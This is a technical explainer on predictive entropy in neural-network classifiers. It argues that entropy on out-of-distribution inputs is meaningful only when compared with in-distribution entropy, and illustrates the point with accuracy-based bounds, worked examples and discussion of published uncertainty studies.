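# Predictive entropy on out-of-distribution inputs, and why it must be compared with in-distribution entropy

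## What predictive entropy is and why it is measured on unfamiliar inputs

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed set of classes. Most current classifiers are neural networks that output a probability for every class, and the predicted label is the class with the highest probability. Predictive entropy summarizes those probabilities in a single number. It is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when every class has the same probability, so researchers use it to measure how unsure a model is about an input.

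Developers normally test a classifier on in-distribution (ID) data, which are held-out examples from the same distribution as its training data. In use, the classifier also meets out-of-distribution (OOD) data, which come from any other distribution, such as pictures from a worse camera or objects that were not in the training set. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a food classifier that receives selfies. The classifier has no "none of these" class, so its probabilities for the various dishes must still add up to one. If the probabilities are spread thinly, the application can decline to answer or pass the picture to a person, but if one dish gets 99%, the output looks the same as a good prediction. Measuring entropy on unfamiliar inputs shows which of the two happens.

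### From logits to entropy

The last layer of a classifier with K classes produces K real numbers for each input, the logits z_1, …, z_K. A larger logit means more support for that class, but logits can be negative and have no fixed total. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(z_k) / [exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K)]

With three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 0, the exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The predictive entropy is the Shannon entropy of these probabilities,

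H(p) = −Σ p_k ln p_k,

where the sum runs over all K classes and a class with zero probability contributes nothing. For the three-class example it comes to 0.44. The natural logarithm makes the unit the nat; some papers take logarithms to base 2 and report bits, at 1.44 bits to the nat. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call this entropy the most direct measure of a classifier's total uncertainty.

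If a classifier for the ten handwritten digits puts probability 1 on "7", the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. If it splits the probability evenly between "4" and "9", the entropy is −2 × 0.5 × ln 0.5 = ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If it gives each digit 0.1, the entropy reaches its maximum, ln 10 = 2.30 nats. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally likely classes that would produce it, which is 1, 2 and 10 in these three cases. The maximum grows with the number of classes, to 4.61 nats for 100 classes and 6.91 for 1,000. An entropy of 2 nats is therefore close to total uncertainty for a digit classifier but fairly modest for a model with a thousand classes.

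A simpler measure is confidence, the probability of the top class. Entropy usually falls as confidence rises, but it also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. A ten-class prediction with 50% on one class and 50% on another has an entropy of 0.69 nats. If the first class stays at 50% and the other nine share the rest equally, confidence is unchanged but the entropy is 1.79 nats.

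### Shifted inputs and new-class inputs

OOD inputs fall into two groups that call for different behaviour. Shifted inputs differ from the training data but still belong to one of the model's classes, such as a blurred photograph of a dog given to a model with a dog class. New-class inputs belong to none of the model's classes, like the selfie in the food classifier. Yang and colleagues call these two kinds of change covariate shift and semantic shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) treats them as separate axes, one for the attributes that determine an object's category and one for everything that can vary within a category. An input can differ from the training data on both axes at once. For example, a test set of new objects may also come from different cameras or websites, so a detector that seems to detect the new objects may be responding to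 the change in image style. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) identifies this problem in much of the earlier work on detecting new classes.

A shifted input still has a correct answer, and the model may well predict it. The model's uncertainty should therefore increase as its error rate rises, and by a matching amount. If blur cuts accuracy from 95% to 70%, average confidence should also fall to about 70%, and entropy should rise accordingly. A model that output a uniform distribution on mildly blurred inputs would discard predictions that were mostly right. For this reason, *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* criticizes benchmarks that treat shifted inputs as ones a model should reject.

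When an input belongs to a new class, every answer on the list is wrong, so the model's predictions should be uncertain, with entropies near ln K. Yang and colleagues hold that the model should make no prediction for such inputs. In practice, that usually means withholding the answer when an uncertainty score, such as entropy, exceeds a chosen threshold.

### Scoring probabilities against labels

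When the correct class is known, one can check a model's probabilities directly. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, if a calibrated model makes 100 predictions, each at a confidence of 0.8, then 80 should be correct (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*). Expected calibration error (ECE) estimates how far a model is from being calibrated. To compute it, one sorts the predictions into bins by confidence, takes the absolute gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions.

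On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues used 15 bins and measured an ECE of 16.5% for a 110-layer network and 4.9% for LeNet, a much smaller and older network. The larger network was more accurate, but its average confidence was much higher than its accuracy. Gillis and Trappenberg note that newer architectures are often better calibrated without any correction, but *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) still describes overconfidence as a widely reported problem.

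Good calibration alone does not make a model useful. If the ten digits are equally common, a model that predicts a uniform distribution for every image has 10% confidence and 10% accuracy, so its ECE is zero even though it has learned nothing. Two other scores penalise such a model. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the ideal ones (1 for the true class, 0 for the rest), averaged over the classes. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is −ln of the probability the model gave the true class, so it is 0.11 when that probability is 90% and 4.61 when it is 1%. Both are proper scoring rules, which means that a model gets its best expected score by predicting the true probabilities. Lower is better for both, as for ECE.

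Entropy is the average NLL a model would have if labels occurred with the probabilities it predicts. Unlike NLL, it can be computed without labels. If a digit classifier is given a letter of the alphabet, no class is correct, so accuracy, ECE, Brier score and NLL cannot be computed. Entropy still can, because it depends only on the predicted probabilities. This explains much of its popularity for inputs from new classes.

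### Ways of producing the probabilities

The simplest source of probabilities is the softmax output of a single trained network. Temperature scaling adjusts that output after training by dividing all the logits by one constant, the temperature T, chosen to minimise NLL on validation data. With T = 2, the logits 4, 2 and 0 from the earlier example become 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities become 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, and the entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.83 nats. The order of the classes stays the same, so accuracy does too. For the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling reduced the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) recommends it for comparing models fairly, because differences in overall confidence can hide other trends in calibration.

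Mattei and Loureiro prove that raising the temperature T raises the entropy H of every prediction whose logits are not all equal. With β = 1/T, the derivative of H with respect to β is −β times the variance of the logits under the model's own probabilities. Anyone can therefore raise a model's entropy without teaching it anything about unfamiliar inputs. They also prove that NLL on the validation data is lowest exactly at the temperature where the model's average entropy on that data equals its average NLL. After temperature scaling, the general level of entropy on familiar data therefore follows from how well the model predicts.

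Other methods average several predictions for the same input. Variational inference learns a distribution for each of the network's weights, typically a mean and a variance, which doubles the number of parameters. At test time it draws several sets of weights, computes the class probabilities under each and averages them. Monte Carlo dropout adds no parameters. Standard dropout switches off a random fraction of a network's hidden units at each training step. Monte Carlo dropout keeps doing this at test time, runs the same input through the network repeatedly and averages the outputs.

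A deep ensemble consists of several networks trained separately from different random starts. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, by Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, proposed it in 2017 as an alternative to more elaborate Bayesian methods, with five networks as the default. Each network sees the whole training set, and the ensemble's prediction is the plain average of their probabilities. Training and running five networks takes five times as much computation as one, but the members differ more. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, separately trained networks reach distinct solutions to the training problem, whereas the usual forms of variational inference and Monte Carlo dropout sample variations around a single solution and tend to understate uncertainty far from the training data.

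### Ambiguous data and limited knowledge

High entropy can have two causes. One is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data. For example, a scrawled digit may sit halfway between a 4 and a 9, and more training data would not settle which it is. The other is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the model's limited knowledge and would shrink with more data of the right sort. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, point out that the entropy of a prediction does not show whether an input lies in a region where classes overlap or far outside the training data. This matters in practice because a developer may want to collect and label more of the unfamiliar inputs, while the same effort spent on ambiguous digits would achieve little.

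Methods that average several predictions offer some help, because their total entropy splits into two parts:

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + ensemble disagreement

Disagreement, also called mutual information, is the part of the total entropy that arises because the members predict different things. Researchers commonly interpret the members' average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and their disagreement as epistemic uncertainty. In a two-class problem, the following pairs of members all have the same total entropy.

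| Member A | Member B | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 100/0 | 0/100 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| 90/10 | 10/90 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 |
| 60/40 | 40/60 | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |

In the first pair, both members predict 50/50. In the second, the members predict opposite answers with certainty, which suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. The average prediction is 50/50 in both cases, so its entropy alone can't distinguish them. The difference can't be detected with a single network either, because there is no second prediction to compare.

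In the last pair, the two members favour different classes, yet the measured disagreement is almost zero because both predictions are so diffuse. Gillis and Trappenberg list this weakness among the published criticisms of the split into aleatoric and epistemic parts. They also caution that the split is a modelling convention, since the same variability can count as either, depending on the kind of model and the features it receives.

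*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) notes that disagreement is never negative, by Jensen's inequality. An ensemble's entropy is therefore at least the average entropy of its members on every input, familiar or not. Disagreement is also at most the logarithm of the number of members. If five networks are each certain of a different digit, the ensemble's entropy is ln 5 = 1.61 nats, compared with 2.30 nats for a uniform prediction over the ten digits.

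### How the practice began

*A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. Their method used only the softmax output and treated inputs with low confidence as suspect. On its own, however, the confidence value was misleading. A network trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, gave random noise an average confidence of 91%. Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute this to the exponential in the softmax function, which turns small differences between logits into large differences in probability and makes near-uniform outputs rare.

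The same scores were much better at separating OOD inputs from ordinary test data. Hendrycks and Gimpel measured this by AUROC, the chance that a random OOD input gets a higher uncertainty score than a random ID input, where 0.5 is guessing. The AUROC was 0.90 for digits against that same noise and 0.95 for a CIFAR-10 classifier, trained on ten kinds of object, against photographs of scenes. The method was not much better than guessing where the new data resembled the old, with an AUROC of 0.61 for a part-of-speech tagger trained on newswire and tested on weblogs. They also tried scoring inputs by how far the softmax output diverged from a uniform distribution. This divergence equals ln K − H(p), so it ranks inputs by entropy in reverse order. Its results were close to those from confidence.

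Lakshminarayanan and colleagues went beyond scores by plotting the whole distribution of predictive entropies. They trained networks on MNIST and computed the predictive entropy for every image in two test sets, the MNIST digits and NotMNIST, which contains letters in the same image format. They drew a histogram for each set using one, five and ten networks. The true probabilities of the digit classes are unknown for a letter, so their criterion was only that predictions on letters be closer to uniform than predictions on digits.

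On the digits, deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout both had low entropy. On the letters, the ensembles' entropy rose quickly with the number of networks, while the entropy distribution for Monte Carlo dropout still peaked near zero, so it classified some letters as digits with near certainty. The ensemble members agreed most on the letter I, which looks like a 1. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found a similar contrast between the two methods when they trained on house numbers and tested on CIFAR-10's photographs of objects. They also trained ensembles on the dog categories of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, and uncertainty on its other categories improved as the ensembles grew.

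Ovadia and colleagues used the approach in a large 2019 benchmark of uncertainty methods, and it has since spread beyond machine learning. Prakash, Desai and Srijith (2026) trained networks to sort galaxies into nine shapes. They used predictive entropy and Monte Carlo dropout to identify unreliable classifications, and a separate distance-based score to identify objects unlike anything in the training set.

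## Why entropy on unfamiliar inputs means little without a baseline

Suppose a ten-class classifier has a mean predictive entropy of 1.3 nats on OOD data. If it averages 0.1 nats on ID test data, its entropy is much higher on unfamiliar inputs, and a threshold between the two values would catch many of them. If it also averages 1.3 nats on ID test data, its mean entropy is no higher on unfamiliar inputs. Distinguishing these cases requires the entropy rise, which is the model's mean entropy on OOD data minus its mean entropy on ID test data.

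A model can have high entropy on ID data because it is often wrong and rightly unsure, or because it is underconfident, meaning its probabilities are more spread out than its accuracy warrants. In both cases its entropy on OOD data will usually be high too, even if nothing in the model responds to unfamiliarity.

### How accuracy limits entropy on familiar data

If a model's average confidence equals its accuracy, its accuracy restricts its mean entropy to a range, though not to a single value. Equality on average is a weaker condition than calibration, which requires confidence and accuracy to match at every level of confidence. The range follows from limits on the entropy of a single prediction.

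Take one input, and let u be the probability that the model gives to all classes other than its top class, so that its confidence is 1 − u. The entropy is largest when the other K − 1 classes share u equally. It then consists of the uncertainty about whether the top class is right, which is the binary entropy h(u) = −u ln u − (1 − u) ln(1 − u), plus u times the uncertainty about which of the other classes is right, which is ln(K − 1). Hence

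H ≤ h(u) + u ln(K − 1).

The entropy is smallest when as few classes as possible share u. If confidence is at least 50%, a single class can take all of u, and the entropy is h(u). This curve starts at 0, reaches ln 2 at u = 0.5 and bulges upwards in between, so it never drops below the straight line 2u ln 2 that joins those two points. If confidence is below 50%, a single class cannot take all of u, because it would then become the top class. With a confidence of 40%, for example, the most concentrated split is 40/40/20, which has an entropy of 1.05 nats, while the line is at 0.83. Sason and Verdú (2017), in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, give a formula for the minimum at every confidence, and it always stays on or above the line. So

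H ≥ 2u ln 2.

The next step is to average over the test set. The lower limit is a straight line, so it carries over to averages unchanged. The upper limit is a concave curve, and the average of a concave function is never more than the function's value at the average, so it carries over too. The average of u is 1 minus the average confidence. If average confidence equals accuracy, that is the error rate e, and

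2e ln 2 ≤ mean entropy ≤ h(e) + e ln(K − 1).

The upper limit is Fano's inequality, from the early 1950s. The lower limit can be written as an error probability of at most half the entropy in bits, a result Sason and Verdú credit to Hellman and Raviv, among others. Both theorems concern true probabilities and the best possible guess. A classifier's entropy is computed from its own probabilities, which may be wrong, and the condition on average confidence connects those probabilities to its actual errors.

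For ten classes the limits are as follows, in nats.

| Accuracy | Lowest mean entropy | Highest mean entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 95% | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| 90% | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0.94 |
| 70% | 0.42 | 1.27 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 1.79 |

The ranges for 95% and 70% do not overlap, so if each model's average confidence equals its accuracy, the less accurate model must have the higher in-distribution entropy, whatever method produced its probabilities.

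A model's place within its range depends on how it distributes its uncertainty. A model with 95% accuracy reaches the lower limit if it is certain about 90% of the inputs and evenly split between two classes on the other 10%. It reaches the upper limit if it gives its top class 95% probability on every input and splits the rest equally among the other nine. The upper limit grows with the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, the range is 0.07 to 0.54 nats at 95% accuracy and 0.42 to 2.68 nats at 70%, so the two ranges overlap slightly.

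Results from Conde, Barros and colleagues (2023), in *Approaching Test Time Augmentation in the Context of Uncertainty Calibration*, allow a rough check. They trained one ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and another on CIFAR-100, then applied temperature scaling to both. This makes mean entropy equal mean NLL on the validation data, so the NLL on test data should be close to the ID entropy. For CIFAR-10, the test NLL was 0.19, and the limits on mean entropy at the network's accuracy of 94.2% are 0.08 and 0.35. For CIFAR-100, the test NLL was 1.02, and the limits at 72.8% accuracy are 0.38 and 1.84. The ID entropies of the two networks thus probably differed by a factor of about five.

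### An accurate and an inaccurate model compared

Two hypothetical ten-class models are both at the upper limit for their accuracy on in-distribution data. A third ignores its input and always predicts the uniform distribution.

| Model | ID accuracy | ID entropy | OOD entropy | Entropy rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 0.31 | 1.20 | 0.89 |
| B | 70% | 1.27 | 1.30 | 0.03 |
| Uniform | 10% | 2.30 | 2.30 | 0 |

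Ranking the models by OOD entropy alone puts the uniform model first, then B, then A. Ranking them by how much entropy rises from in-distribution to OOD data reverses that order. If the other nine classes always share the remaining probability equally, model A's confidence falls from 95% to about 72% on the OOD data, and model B's falls from 70% to 69%.

The difference matters in practice. Suppose an application declines to answer when entropy exceeds 0.8 nats, and the entropies of individual inputs are close to these averages. With model A, it would answer on ordinary inputs and decline on unfamiliar ones, but with model B it would decline on nearly everything. Raising the threshold would not help much, because B's entropies are almost the same on both kinds of input.

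The uniform model is an extreme case, but some published criteria would rank it first. Conde and colleagues expect a reliable model to have the highest possible entropy on OOD samples. Kristiadi, Däubener and Fischer (2019), in *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification with Compound Density Networks*, also treat a maximum-entropy prediction as ideal for OOD data, but they report confidence on ID data beside confidence on OOD data. Their results show that one method was less accurate and less confident on MNIST than all the others, which makes its low confidence on other data less impressive.

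*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) reports entropy on both kinds of data and finds patterns like those of A and B in trained networks. One of its tests uses ImageNet-O, a set of photographs from outside the usual ImageNet classes. A standard convolutional network had high entropy on both the ID and the OOD images. The gap between ID and OOD entropy was larger for a random-set network, which can assign probability to sets of classes as well as single classes. A Bayesian network in the comparison was more uncertain about ID samples than about OOD samples, so its entropy rise was negative, which readers could not have known from its OOD entropy alone.

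### High entropy from underconfidence

Two models with the same accuracy can also have very different entropies. Suppose a ten-class model gives one class a logit of 5 and the other nine a logit of 0. At a temperature of 1, its confidence is 94% and its entropy is 0.34 nats. At a temperature of 2, its confidence is 58% and its entropy is 1.62 nats, but its accuracy is unchanged. If all the model's predictions on ID data looked like this and 94% of them were correct, the model would be roughly calibrated at the lower temperature and badly underconfident at the higher one.

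The same change also affects OOD inputs. Suppose a typical unfamiliar image gets a logit of 3 for one class and 0 for the others.

| Temperature | Entropy with a top logit of 5 (ID) | Entropy with a top logit of 3 (OOD) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 1.30 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 1.62 | 2.10 | 0.49 |

Doubling the temperature halves the entropy difference between the two inputs, though it would look like an improvement from the OOD entropy alone, which rises from 1.30 to 2.10 nats. The same input has the higher entropy at both temperatures, so a measure that depends only on order, such as AUROC, would not change here.

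This affects how to read some published rankings of calibration methods. Conde and colleagues applied several methods to a network trained on CIFAR-10 and compared its mean entropy on aerial photographs. They then swapped the two datasets. Isotonic regression, which recalibrates a trained network with a fitted increasing function, gave the highest OOD entropy both times. Temperature scaling and the two methods Conde and colleagues developed also did well. None of these methods changes the network's accuracy, so accuracy cannot explain the result. But a temperature that raises entropy on aerial photographs also raises it on the CIFAR-10 test images. The comparison omits ID entropy, so it does not establish that temperature scaling made unfamiliar images any easier to distinguish from familiar ones.

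Training choices can have a similar effect. In *Variational Inference of overparameterized Bayesian Neural Networks*, Huix, Durmus and colleagues (2022) studied a parameter τ that controls how strongly training pulls the distribution of the weights towards the prior, the distribution assumed before seeing any data. They trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 at several values of τ and plotted its predictive entropies on 5,000 CIFAR-10 test images and 5,000 images from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. At very small τ, the network was highly confident on CIFAR-10, and its entropies on SVHN were widely spread. As τ increased, entropy rose on both datasets, but more on SVHN. When τ was too large, the weights stayed close to the prior, and the entropies on both datasets were concentrated at high values.

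Ranking these networks by their SVHN entropy would put the one with the largest τ first, although it had learned least from its training data. Accuracy also fell at large τ, and ECE was low there because the network's confidence was as low as its accuracy. Like model B or, in the extreme, the uniform model, such a network has about the right average confidence and high entropy on every input. At moderate τ, the larger increase on SVHN may have been a real gain, but one can judge that only by comparing the SVHN entropies with the in-distribution ones.

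In *Structured Dropout Variational Inference for Bayesian Neural Networks*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) trained AlexNet, an older image network, on CIFAR-10 and used SVHN and CIFAR-100 as OOD data. Monte Carlo dropout and Bayes by Backprop, a common form of variational inference, had high entropy on the OOD data. Both also appeared underconfident on CIFAR-10 itself, which Nguyen and colleagues suggest may explain the high OOD entropy. They suspect that the networks had underfitted the training data and were therefore inaccurate.

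Their accuracy figures only partly support this explanation. Bayes by Backprop had the lowest accuracy of the eight methods, at 65.4%, but Monte Carlo dropout reached 75.2%, not far below the best method's 78.2%. An ordinary network with a single set of weights was less accurate than dropout, at 69.6%, yet it was overconfident, with the highest ECE of the eight (12.1%). Dropout had the lowest ECE (2.3%), so its probabilities were close to its accuracy on average, and "underconfident" may be the wrong word for them. Nguyen and colleagues expect an accurate, well-calibrated model to have ID entropies mostly near zero, but a ten-class model with 75.2% accuracy and equal average confidence must have a mean entropy between 0.34 and 1.10 nats.

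### A published comparison without ID entropy

A small comparison in *Sampling-based Bayesian Inference with gradient uncertainty* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2018) helps test whether high OOD entropy is usually a by-product of low accuracy, as the argument so far might suggest. Park and colleagues trained the same five-layer network on MNIST with three methods, then measured accuracy on MNIST and mean entropy on the notMNIST letters. All three methods average the predictions from 60 samples. Two are Monte Carlo dropout and stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which adds random noise to the training updates so that the weights at successive steps can serve as samples. The third, their own, collects samples only when the gradients from individual training examples nearly cancel out, which they take as a sign that training is close to a local optimum.

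They report the accuracies and notMNIST entropies in the table below, and treat higher entropy as better. They give no entropy for MNIST. The last two columns apply the limits derived above, assuming that each method's average confidence on MNIST equals its accuracy.

| Method | MNIST accuracy | notMNIST entropy | Possible MNIST entropy | Implied rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues' method | 98.05% | 1.355 | 0.03 to 0.14 | 1.22 to 1.33 |
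| SGLD | 95.34% | 0.107 | 0.06 to 0.29 | −0.18 to 0.04 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 99.39% | 0.665 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.61 to 0.66 |

SGLD has the lowest OOD entropy, but it would have the highest if low accuracy were the main source of that entropy. The lower limit on the entropy of a single prediction, which needs no assumption about calibration, implies that SGLD's average confidence on the letters was at least 1 − 0.107/(2 ln 2), or 92%, although every answer was wrong. Accuracy on digits limits entropy on digits only for a model whose confidence there matches its accuracy. It places no limit on entropy for letters, so it cannot determine the order of the methods when some of them are badly miscalibrated.

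The ranking by Park and colleagues may well be right. All three models are accurate enough that, if their confidence on MNIST matched their accuracy, the missing baselines would be too small to change the order. But their method could have been underconfident on MNIST. If its MNIST entropy were above about 0.7 nats, five times the limit in the table, its entropy would rise less than dropout's. That would be extreme for a model with 98% accuracy, but the temperature example shows that it is possible. Reporting the mean entropy on the MNIST test set, which needs no new data or labels, would have shown whether the ranking was right.

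### How large the rise should be on shifted inputs

Accuracy also matters on shifted inputs because a model's uncertainty should rise only as much as its error rate does. A larger rise in entropy is therefore not always better.

Suppose that a ten-class model's accuracy falls from 95% to 70% under heavy noise. If average confidence equals accuracy on both datasets, mean entropy must be between 0.07 and 0.31 nats without the noise and between 0.42 and 1.27 nats with it, so it rises by at least 0.11 and at most 1.20 nats. If accuracy falls only to 90%, the range is 0.14 to 0.54 nats, which overlaps the range at 95%. Mean entropy could then rise, fall or stay the same, even though average confidence still equals accuracy. Accuracy has to fall from 95% to below about 78% before these limits guarantee a rise.

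This changes how to judge models A and B if their OOD data were shifted inputs. Model A's entropy of 1.20 nats would be plausible if its accuracy had dropped to 70%. If its accuracy were still 93%, the upper limit would be 0.41 nats, and A's entropy would be much too high. Model B's tiny rise in entropy would be appropriate if the shift had lowered its accuracy from 70% to 69%, but that justification wouldn't apply to inputs from new classes.

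When labels are available for the shifted inputs, the lower limit provides a test for overconfidence. If the error rate on those inputs is e and the mean entropy is below 2e ln 2, average confidence must exceed accuracy. For example, a model with 70% accuracy on noisy images has a lower limit of 0.42 nats. If its mean entropy is 0.30 nats, its average confidence must be at least 78%. Similarly, a mean entropy above the upper limit, h(e) + e ln(K − 1), proves underconfidence.

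The test can miss overconfidence. If model B's accuracy on its OOD data were only 40%, the lower limit would be 0.83 nats. B's entropy of 1.30 would pass, even though its confidence of about 69% would be far above its accuracy. Anyone who has the predictions and labels can detect every such mismatch by comparing average confidence with accuracy. The entropy test is mainly useful for published results that give accuracy and mean entropy but not confidence.

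When inputs are unfamiliar, a network's uncertainty often rises by less than its error rate. Conde and colleagues added noise and blur to the CIFAR-10 test images and measured calibration again. After temperature scaling, the network's expected calibration error (ECE) was 1.2% on the original images and 22.4% on the altered ones. For a network trained on one collection of aerial photographs, ECE rose from 3.0% to 20.0% when they tested it on images of the same kinds of scene from another collection. ECE does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, but the most likely explanation is that confidence fell by much less than accuracy. Ovadia and colleagues had studied this pattern across many methods in 2019.

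## How to measure the rise in entropy

The entropy rise compares a model's entropy on in-distribution (ID) and out-of-distribution (OOD) data, so the model must be identical for both, including its weights, temperature and number of ensemble members or dropout passes. Anyone who uses temperature scaling should fit the temperature on ID validation data and keep it fixed. Choosing the temperature that gives the largest rise on the OOD data would tune the model on the test data.

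The ID entropy should come from held-out test data, because networks are usually more certain about examples they trained on. Suppose a network averages 0.02 nats on its training images and 0.15 nats on test images from the same distribution. With the training images as the baseline, even ordinary test images would show a rise of 0.13 nats. pytorch-ood's *CIFAR 100*, an example script for a library of OOD detectors, fits the detectors on the training images of CIFAR-100, then scores the test images together with each OOD dataset. It preprocesses all the images in the same way, so differences in preprocessing don't affect the comparison.

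### Choosing the unfamiliar data

A model can be unsure about one kind of unfamiliar input and confident about another, so a single OOD dataset is not enough. A reasonable selection includes shifted inputs and new-class inputs, with the new-class inputs drawn from both "near" sets, which resemble the training data, and "far" sets, which do not. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) gives ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O as examples of near sets, and textures, MNIST digits and SVHN house numbers as examples of far sets. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, CIFAR-100 is a common near set and SVHN a common far set. CIFAR-10-C provides shifted inputs, which are copies of the CIFAR-10 test images with noise, blur and other corruptions at five levels of severity.

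The AUROC depends on how severely the images are corrupted. Margaryan and Hamelryck (2026), in *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors*, used entropy to separate CIFAR-10-C images from the originals. For one small classifier, the AUROC was 0.70 averaged over all five severity levels and 0.78 at the highest.

Two datasets can have different labels and still show the same things, as *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* notes. This is a particular problem with near OOD sets. If a model has a class for toasters, a photograph labelled "kitchen" may clearly show a toaster, and low entropy would then be correct. Some researchers filter such images out of the OOD set before testing.

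It also helps to check what a paper means by OOD, because researchers have no consensus on whether shifted inputs count, according to *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*. That paper's benchmarks have four groups: ordinary ID data, shifted ID data, near OOD and far OOD. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a later benchmark, includes a test in which a detector must separate the two OOD groups from the two ID groups. High entropy on a blurred photo of a dog would count against a model in that test, but in its favour in a test that treats CIFAR-10-C as OOD.

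Results for each OOD dataset should be reported separately. The published scores for pytorch-ood's script are averages over nine datasets, ranging from CIFAR-10, which is similar to CIFAR-100, to MNIST. A model could score well on average and still be confident about nearly every input in one of these datasets.

### From predictions to histograms

The next step is to compute one entropy for each input. For an ensemble or Monte Carlo dropout, this means averaging the members' probabilities before taking the entropy. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, use the same order but let each member have its own weight. Averaging the members' entropies instead leaves out the disagreement between members.

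The entropy of an ensemble's averaged prediction can be much higher than the average of its members' entropies. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and measured their entropy on SVHN. Entropy averaged 0.48 nats for a single network and 0.83 nats for a deep ensemble of such networks. Averaging the members' own entropies would have given a figure near 0.48, since each member is a network of the same kind.

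One can plot the entropies of the ID and OOD inputs as two histograms on the same axis, scaled to equal area because the datasets often differ in size. The histograms show what fraction of OOD inputs have entropy near zero, meaning the model is confident on unfamiliar data, and what fraction of ID inputs have entropy so high that a threshold would reject them by mistake.

An accurate model gives most ID inputs an entropy close to zero, so they form one tall spike on an axis that runs up to ln K. Margaryan and Hamelryck deal with this by plotting smoothed histograms twice, once over the full range and once from 0 to 0.12 nats. A logarithmic axis also works, but the difference between two mean log entropies is the logarithm of a ratio of geometric means, so it behaves like an entropy ratio rather than an entropy rise.

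A histogram can show overlap that a comparison of means would miss. Aldomà and colleagues tested an ensemble of five CIFAR-10 networks on a mixture of 80% CIFAR-10 and 20% SVHN images. Their histogram showed that the share of SVHN images increased with entropy, but the high-entropy region still contained many CIFAR-10 images, so a threshold there would reject images from both datasets.

### Five summaries of the comparison

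Papers usually condense the two histograms into one or two numbers. The table lists five, with the main things that each leaves out.

| Summary | Calculation | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy rise | Mean OOD entropy − mean ID entropy | The starting level, the number of classes and the overlap |
| Entropy ratio | Mean OOD entropy ÷ mean ID entropy | The size of the change in nats and the overlap |
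| Share of headroom | Entropy rise ÷ (ln K − mean ID entropy) | The size of the change in nats and the overlap |
| AUROC | Share of ID–OOD pairs in which the OOD input has the higher entropy, counting ties as half | The size of the differences |
| False-positive rate at 95% detection | Share of ID inputs above the threshold that catches 95% of OOD inputs | Every other threshold |

Headroom is the difference between a model's mean ID entropy and the maximum possible entropy, ln K for K classes. Dividing the rise in mean entropy from ID to OOD inputs by the headroom gives the share of headroom used. This share is not an established measure, but it accounts for the number of classes. A rise from 0.40 to 1.60 nats uses 63% of the headroom with ten classes and 29% with 100. A share of 100% would be ideal for inputs from new classes but usually far too high for shifted inputs.

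The first three summaries all use the same two means, yet they can rank models differently. Here are four hypothetical ten-class models.

| Model | ID entropy | OOD entropy | Rise | Ratio | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 10 | 8% |
| D | 0.40 | 1.60 | 1.20 | 4 | 63% |
| E | 0.10 | 1.30 | 1.20 | 13 | 54% |
| F | 1.20 | 2.20 | 1.00 | 1.8 | 91% |

Model C has a higher ratio than D, but its OOD entropy is only 0.20 nats, which is typical of a confident prediction. Its ratio is high because its ID entropy is tiny. Halving that entropy to 0.01 would double the ratio but barely change the rise. Model F has the highest share of headroom because its ID entropy is already close to the maximum. It is therefore very unsure about ID data, which readers couldn't tell from the share alone.

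Means can also hide how much the ID and OOD entropy distributions overlap. Suppose a model has entropies of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 nats on five ID inputs, and consider two possible sets of OOD entropies.

| OOD entropies | Rise | Ratio | AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.50 | 2.7 | 1.00 | 0% |
| 0.05, 0.06, 0.07, 1.82, 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.7 | 0.40 | 100% |

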